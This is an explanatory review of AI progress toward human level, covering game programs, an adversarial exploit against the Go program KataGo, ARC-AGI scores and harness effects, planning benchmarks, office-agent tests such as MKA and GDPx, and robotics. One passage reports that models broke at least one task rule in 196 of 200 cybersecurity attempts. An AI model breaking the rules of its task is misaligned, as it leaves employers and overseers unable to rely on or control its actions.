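None of these programs could play any of the other four games. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess, and AlphaStar played only one of StarCraft's three races, on a single map. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning methods of this kind typically needed a separate program for every game. The victories show that researchers could build an expert at a game they had chosen in advance, which is weak evidence that a machine could cope with a game nobody had prepared it for.

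### Go programs that lose to strange play

A program that is very strong on average can still have a serious weakness, even in the one game it plays. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human champion. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it, and KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. This worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

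KataGo's developer added positions from adversarial attacks to the Go program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a modified attack still won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. After more retraining, another attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The shapes it misplayed were easy for a person to handle.

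Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about 0.3% of the points. That holds only if the weaker player plays roughly like the opponents whose games produced the ratings, and those opponents hardly ever try to build the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges. A program can therefore beat every champion and still be worse than an amateur in some positions, and its rating doesn't reflect this. People have blind spots too, but a champion who lost this way would probably see through the trick after a game or two, while KataGo keeps losing to it until someone retrains the program.

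### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

Another approach is to test machines on puzzles they haven't seen. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1) for this purpose in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with the colour of its border", and apply it to a new grid.

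The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that more than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, averaging about five minutes on each. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post on early results, people averaged 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The winning entry in a 2025 competition scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% by July 2026.

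The best models are now well ahead of the average participant on ARC puzzles, but practice may explain part of the lead. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the right colours for ARC puzzles, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

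### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces still puzzles with 135 small games, or environments. Each is turn-based and uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the aim is to cover all the yellow targets. On the third level, the player can also move the mirror line.

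The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and fall. The Foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

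The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the machine takes a moves, the machine's score for that level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A machine that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A machine that finishes only the first four levels of a six-level game, in as many moves as the person, gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many moves on each of those levels, it gets 12%.

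Because of the squaring, quite different performances can produce the same low score. A machine would score about 8% if it finished every level in 3.6 times the human number of moves, but also if it finished one game in twelve in the human number of moves and made no progress in the others. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it presses a key without lowering its score.

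### How people did

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, according to the paper. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the number of people at 458. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. People saw each game only once and usually had about 20 minutes for it.

The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. This is true by design, because the Foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could finish. In the published records of the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

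The human standard h also comes only from people who finished the level. At first it was the second-best player's number of moves. In April 2026 the Foundation changed it to the median of those who finished, partly because one lucky run could set an unreasonably high standard. An ordinary participant would therefore score considerably below 100%. In the five public games that exactly ten people tried, the levels the average person finished were worth at most 67% of the marks, before any deduction for wasted moves. The private games are harder for people, so the figure for those would probably be lower.

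### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model reached 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the ARC Prize Foundation's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. A machine gets at least 4% for any level it finishes, because the Foundation stops it after five times as many moves as a human takes. Opus 4.6's score therefore means that it finished little beyond a few of the easy first levels.

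The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports the next scores as 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. All these scores are from private games under the Foundation's standard conditions, so they are reasonably comparable.

Some of the rise may again reflect practice. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof it did. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules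 in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Testing on private ARC-AGI-3 games can rule out memorised answers, but not practice with the format.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness. With the Standard harness, the model chooses some notes to keep after each move and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

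| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, probably because it had to work out so much again at every move. It did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain and suggests that the scores are noisy. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

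The main argument for using Astra's 62.7% is that it came from the Standard harness, which treats all models alike. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 62.7% is also the only one of Astra's two scores that can be fairly compared with earlier models' scores. The Next Web admits that it was among the many outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score with the Standard harness. That comparison implies a thirteenfold difference, but with the same harness Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol.

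OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for the other side in July. It showed a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, the company didn't develop them for the test, and testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out a harness built for the benchmark.

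The Decoder's headline comparison in that article may be unfair. It compares Sol's 38.3% with the two settings to Opus 5's 30.2%, but the 38.3% was probably for the easier public games, on which Opus 5 had scored 40.7% under official conditions. OpenAI said Sol's scores had tripled, and 38.3% is about three times Sol's earlier 13.3% on the public games but almost five times its 7.8% on the private ones.

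The 62.7% figure is better for measuring progress from one model to the next. For comparing Astra with people, 99.9% seems fairer, since the participants in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. Even 62.7% may be higher than an ordinary participant would score.

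Astra compares less well with people on cost. Its cheapest way to reach 99.9% cost about $340 a game across the 55 private games, while a person's attempt cost about $13. If people solve 42% of games and earn the bonus each time, a solved game costs about $35, so Astra was still roughly ten times as expensive.

### How much a harness can add

Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how much the harness matters by building one around GPT-5.6 Sol piece by piece. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

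| Change to the harness | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids as numbers | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3% |
| More moves and more time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8% |
| Two files of notes | 70.1% |
| All past pictures, which the model can look back at and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colours of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

The full harness, VISTA, contains no strategy for any particular game, and Opus 5 scored 100% with it. These results suggest that both models had far more ability than their official scores implied. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that the public games were released before the models and may be in their training data, so a test on the private games would be more convincing.

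The Foundation had good reasons to distrust special harnesses. Researchers at Duke University designed one around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one. To make the same point, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

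No official ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have appeared by late November 2026. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the Foundation's competition, which uses a separate set of hidden games. Competitors have nine hours and no internet access, so they can't use a model like Astra. Smaller systems that fit those limits are evidently still far behind.

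### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published the human results, it presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI didn't exist yet. Astra has closed that gap, at least with the adapter. At the launch, OpenAI's president suggested that people might later see Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

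ARC Prize disagrees, and said at the start that top marks would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, while real situations are much more open-ended. This position is consistent, because a machine that learns these games may still be unable to learn many other things.

The Foundation had wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. ARC Prize now reports that the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. Passing the test is therefore evidence of an ability that these models lacked in March, when the Foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach.

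### Ordinary video games

Designers made the ARC-AGI-3 games for a test, so results from games that people made for fun are a useful check. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) describes 100 games modelled on popular ones from Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam. Seven leading models played short episodes, and even the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. The models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked.

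By October, GPT-5.6 Sol with the VISTA harness had beaten the human median on the ten public AI GameStore games. It also beat new human players on GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games. Like the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, these results depend on both a newer model and a better harness. The result on the ten games is a geometric mean, so scoring four times the human median in one game offsets scoring a quarter of it in another.

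*Game2Player* (November 2026) reports less impressive results. On its own set of games, PlayerBench, the strongest commercial models made only about 60% of the possible progress. The paper also tested whether practice carries over to new games by training small open models on a large collection of games, then trying them on GameWorld, which has no games in common with that collection. The models gained more than 20 points. This is a change from the days of Deep Blue, when skill at one game didn't help with any other.

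The tests consistently show that models improved quickly in 2026 and can now learn many unfamiliar games. They don't consistently show that the gap with people has closed, since near-perfect scores come mainly from simple turn-based games and favourable harnesses. They also provide little evidence about quick reactions, because ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player to move, and *PlaySuite* (2026), a much larger collection of open-source games, pauses while the model chooses its next action. In an ordinary action game, a person has to learn the rules while the enemies keep moving.

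## Planning and long pieces of work

A player who has worked out the rules of a game still has to find a series of moves that wins it. AI researchers call this planning: finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Specialised programs plan very well when someone writes the problem in a formal language. It is less clear how well language models plan, and whether they can keep working towards the goal of an office task for several hours.

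### A three-block problem

Suppose block C is on top of block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on it. This plan works:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a solver that finishes one before starting the other has to undo some of its work. If it puts A on B as soon as A is free, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. Starting with B on C leaves A under both of them.

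A classical planner finds the right order by searching. It reads the problem in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). In a four-block example from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), "(on b3 b1)" means that block 3 is on block 1, and "(clear b3)" means that nothing is on block 3. In the three-block problem, the planner can start by moving C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. It works out the arrangement each move produces, lists the moves available from there, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements, so the search is short. Five blocks can form 501 and ten almost 59 million, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed for AI's slow progress. Good planners therefore estimate which moves are promising and try those first.

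The planner considers only legal moves, so any plan it produces will work if the formal description is right. Many planners will also find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model comes with neither guarantee. It writes a plan as text, which can include illegal moves, such as moving a block that has another on top.

### PlanBench and disguised blocks

The planning researchers Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on block-stacking problems. The problems have at most five blocks, and most can be solved in eight steps or fewer. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early version of the study, neither GPT-3 nor its successor InstructGPT solved any five-block problem. A preliminary human baseline for finding the shortest plan was 70%. GPT-4 also did poorly on most of the block-stacking tests in *PlanBench* (2022),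 which the team updated after GPT-4 came out.

The team also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of the problems but disguises the names, so that "pick up" might become "attack". This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses names only as labels, but a large difference to a model that is adapting one of the many block-stacking solutions in its training data.

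Models that reason at length before answering did better. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's o1 solved 247 of 600 disguised problems (41%) after seeing one worked example. When the problems used random strings for names and o1 saw no example, it solved 224 (37%). The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took more than a minute.

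These problems are now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest block-stacking problem has 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps. The language models worked without tools, and the planning programs they were compared with had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

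| System | Kind | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
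| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the best specialised programs, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the state of the art may well be higher now.

The planners still need far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. The planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

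### Planning or recall

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ordinary language models were retrieving approximate solutions, and that retrieval alone could not solve planning problems in general. Their best evidence came from the tests with disguised names. They argued that a model that can reason about what actions do should do almost as well with new names, at least once it has the translation.

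By this test, newer models depend much less on recall. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, even when random names had replaced the original words. It identified Sokoban, for example, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. After the renaming, the model solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it failed to recognise.

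That is fairly strong evidence against simple recall. But a model can also succeed by applying a known method, which may need very little search. In block stacking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works, and it never moves a block more than twice, so even 477 blocks need fewer than 2,000 steps. The model has to keep track of the blocks for a long time, but it doesn't have to compare many possible plans. It did less well on Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. It solved 15 Sokoban problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On Rovers, it solved 16 and the planner solved 31.

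For most practical purposes, the models can plan, at least when they have a complete and accurate description of the problem. Their reliance on known methods is little reason to deny this, since people rely on known methods too.

A model can also leave the search to a planner. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), small language models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a planner looked for a solution, and the models used its error messages to repair the translation. This beat direct planning by language models in all three domains tested. However, the planner guarantees only that its plan solves the translated problem. If the model leaves out the rule that a hand holds one block at a time, the planner can produce a plan that requires holding two.

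### An hour or two at a computer

Office workers are rarely given a list of permitted actions. They have to find out what the situation is, keep track of what the client asked for, and notice when something has gone wrong. Several tests from 2026 are meant to measure these skills.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can carry out whole professional workflows on a computer, often across several programs. The tasks in the original OSWorld were mostly short and narrow. The new version has 108 tasks, and people take a median of about 1.6 hours on each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). In some tasks, the agent also has to ask a simulated user for information or permission.

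A program checks the final state of the computer and produces two scores. Full completion counts a task only if everything is right, while partial completion gives credit for verified progress. An agent that passed nine out of ten equally weighted checks on every task would score 90% on partial completion and zero on full completion.

The August paper *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen-CUA family fully completed 21.2% of the tasks and scored 53.3% on partial completion, so it earned about 41% of the credit on average for tasks it didn't finish. The smaller model scored 18.5% and 48.4%. The best full-completion score is probably higher by now, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a new standard in computer use in September. Harnesses also differ. The main official results typically come from agents that use only the mouse and keyboard, while LongHorizon-Harness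 also lets its agent type system commands.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that OSWorld 2.0 analyses, including losing track of a requirement, mishandling information from an earlier step, missing something that isn't visible on the screen, and failing to check the result. None of these would matter much in a six-step block problem, where the whole situation fits into a few lines.

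### Professional work with many files

Freelance projects are another source of long tasks, because clients pay for a finished job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used them to measure how much remote work AI could automate. It came out in October 2025, before any of the models compared below, so its original results are a poor guide to the state of the art in late 2026.

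*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent test from Google DeepMind, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which has 200 tasks from 83 occupations. In each task, the agent receives 2 to 45 files, such as floor plans, X-rays, maps and spreadsheets, and usually has to produce a finished document. In one published example, the agent works out from an unlabelled map that the city is Nottingham, combines the map with data on building heights and sunlight, and writes a report ranking the five best council buildings for solar panels.

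An average task has 71 criteria, which experts weight from 1 to 5. The score for a task is

Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and sⱼ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, a report that fails only the second scores 70%. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, does the grading. In a check on 50 tasks it agreed with human experts on 96.2% of the criteria, and its mistakes were more often too lenient than too harsh.

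Singh and colleagues also give a separate score for the harder criteria, meaning those that at least one of four earlier models didn't reliably meet.

| Model | Harder criteria | All criteria | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | 83 minutes | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | 29 minutes | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | 34 minutes | $10.29 |
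| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | 19 minutes | $6.03 |

The top three models are too close to separate statistically. Selecting criteria that earlier models failed lowers the headline figure of 56.6%, much as filtering lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The 73.3% figure is therefore a better measure of how much of a task the best model gets right. Singh and colleagues don't report the share of tasks that a model completed without a mistake, because one trivial slip among 71 checks would make the whole task count as a failure.

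The human comparison is weaker than it looks. The Polish news article *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web) states that an experienced specialist would need three to eight hours for each task. In the paper, those hours also cover collecting the files and writing the criteria, so doing the task itself must take less time. Singh and colleagues also give no score for a specialist who attempted the tasks without having written them, and such a person would presumably miss some of the 71 criteria too.

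Some of the models' failures may come from misreading images rather than from poor planning. When Singh and colleagues removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image viewer, its score on the harder criteria fell by only 5.9 points. The model found workarounds, such as converting images into patterns of text characters, that recovered some of the information in clean technical drawings. These workarounds failed on photographs and medical images, where scores dropped by 34 to 72 points in the cases examined. The experiment shows that the model is very resourceful, but it doesn't establish how many of the remaining errors come from misreading images.

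### GDPx and the 12% score

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a much less favourable result on 2 November 2026. Its test, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, with a default limit of eight hours per task. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, gives the leading scores as 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

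Opus 5.5's 12% is an average across 11 fields, though Tamindir describes it as the share of tasks the model completed. Menow's French account, *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, explains that some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others a continuous scale. SemiAnalysis averages three attempts and weights every field equally. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields (11 × 12 / 9).

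The finance tasks show why the scores are so low. In one task, described by the business site Under30CEO, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that overlooks one important contract gets the same zero as one that never gets started, so a zero is weak evidence of how far an agent is from success.

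Safety filters also lowered some scores. If SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra moves into first place. A refusal is weak evidence of whether a model could have done the work. But in the alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, so an employer couldn't have relied on them even where they produced a result. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers, which gives them some incentive to show that models still have a lot to learn.

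GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and appears in neither set of results. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. A similar gain on MKA would put it roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

### How small errors add up

A model can be close to perfect on short puzzles and still fail at most long tasks, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. With 99% success per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

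| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The larger Qwen-CUA model took an average of 207 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. Under the same assumptions, its full-completion score of 21.2% corresponds to about 99.3% success per step. To complete 90% of the tasks, it would need about 99.95% success per step, or roughly one-fifteenth as many errors. That improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps, which is one reason the research group METR measures models by the length of task they can complete.

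Neither assumption is quite true. Errors tend to cluster, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on Humanity's First Exam. If an agent makes no errors in half of its 100-step tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of the tasks instead of 37%.

The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten is left with errors on only 0.1% of steps, and completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Learning to check its work would therefore help it as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes. Some mistakes are easier to repair than others. An agent can easily fix a wrong formula in a spreadsheet if it looks at the result straight away, but a robot that drops a plate can't undo the mistake.

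Checking is also much harder when the consequences come late. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent pays for research and advertising immediately but may not learn for weeks that it chose badly, and it can't directly see how satisfied its customers are. Most of the models went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules did better than nearly all of them.

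Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, it would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time. Formal puzzles allow such accuracy because every action has a known effect and the model starts with all the facts. The results for Gemini 4 Carbon support the same conclusion.

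| Test | Where the agent finds the facts | What the score measures | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the prompt and attached files, mostly as text and tables | Weighted share of criteria met | 88% |
| MKA | In several attached files, often in pictures | Weighted share of criteria met | 72% |
| GDPx | Anywhere in a simulated workplace | Depends on the field | 11% |

The tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, take experts an average of seven hours (*GDPval*, 2025), so they are probably at least as long as those in MKA. GDPval normally compares a model's work with an expert's, but Singh and colleagues regraded it with the same kind of criteria as their own test. The difference between 88% and 72% therefore seems to come more from what the agent has to find and interpret than from the length of the work. GDPx requires a larger search and is graded differently,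 and the published scores don't separate the effects of these two changes.

They also don't show how far the models are from human level. A specialist who had to search 2,000 unfamiliar files within eight hours would make mistakes too, and the accounts of GDPx by Tamindir, Menow and Under30CEO give no human score. Without one, a reviewer can't tell whether the gap in finance is close to 100 points or much smaller.

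## Robotics, memory and learning from experience

All of that office work happens on a screen, and an agent's job ends when it hands in the result. People also handle physical objects and learn a little from each day's work. Screen-based tests mostly don't measure these two abilities, and machines may well be further behind people in them than in any others.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but he thought it "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

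Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make their brains extremely good at it. These abilities seem simple because people use them without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because people haven't had time to get good at it. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* similarly argues that natural selection is too slow to have highly optimised the newer abilities.

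Much of the record since 1988 fits. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person had to move the pieces for it. But in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the claim. A proper test would take a sample of all possible tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for machines. There are four possible combinations:

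| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for machines** | Judging how bright a picture is | Searching the web |
| **Hard for machines** | Playing football | Predicting share prices |

Researchers rarely discuss judging brightness, because it is too easy, or predicting share prices, because they make no progress on it. If they look only at tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, it will seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa.

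Narayanan also gives counterexamples to the paradox. Computer vision was a standard illustration of it until about 2012, when deep learning on graphics chips made machines much better at recognising objects. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, which solved problems such as stacking blocks, worked only when someone supplied a complete set of rules.

Narayanan is probably right about tasks in general. But a reviewer measuring the distance to human level cares only about things people can do, and among those, everyday physical skills do stand out as a weakness of machines. The record is much weaker evidence that these skills will stay hard, because a shortage of data could explain the same pattern. Stanford HAI notes that language models learn from billions of pages of text, while every piece of robot training data needs either a physical robot or a detailed simulation. If data is the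 main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once someone finds a cheap source of it.

### What robots could do in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence as of February on robots that act without human control. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

| Task | Success | Speed compared with a person | New objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
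| Picking items in a warehouse (Amazon) | Over 99%, according to roboticists | About the same | Many kinds of object, but in a space designed around the robot |
| Folding towels for businesses (DYNA Robotics) | 99% acceptable | About 60%, for napkins | Several new rooms |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95% in a one-hour demonstration | About a quarter | Not shown |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | A fifth for simple items, a tenth or less for jeans | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
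| Unlocking with a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% on average across a set of hard tasks | About a fifth | Not shown |

Even the speeds are uncertain. DYNA's robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need a minute to fold a napkin. Unless the fold was elaborate, the robot is probably slower than 60% of human speed. Speed matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

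A new home is a much harder test for a robot than a familiar one. Physical Intelligence trained one of its models on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy bedrooms in homes not included in that data. The model did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. For most other household tasks, nobody has shown that a robot can do them in a new home. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad by February.

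In the largest test on real robots that Rivière and Denain cite, the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on physical robots and 47,000 in simulation. Robots trained on a broad range of data before practising a task did at least as well on nearly every task as robots trained on that task alone. But the institute was comparing two training methods, so the result doesn't show how close either came to human performance.

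The largest independent test of housework seems to be BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities. In its 2025 competition, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks in a held-out test and scored 26% with partial credit for finished steps. The homes in BEHAVIOR-1K are simulated, though Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* describes the result as success in 12% of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* contrasts the 12.4% with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, an older benchmark, and describes the difference as one between the lab and the living room. RLBench is also a simulation, so the gap more likely comes from BEHAVIOR-1K's longer and more varied tasks.

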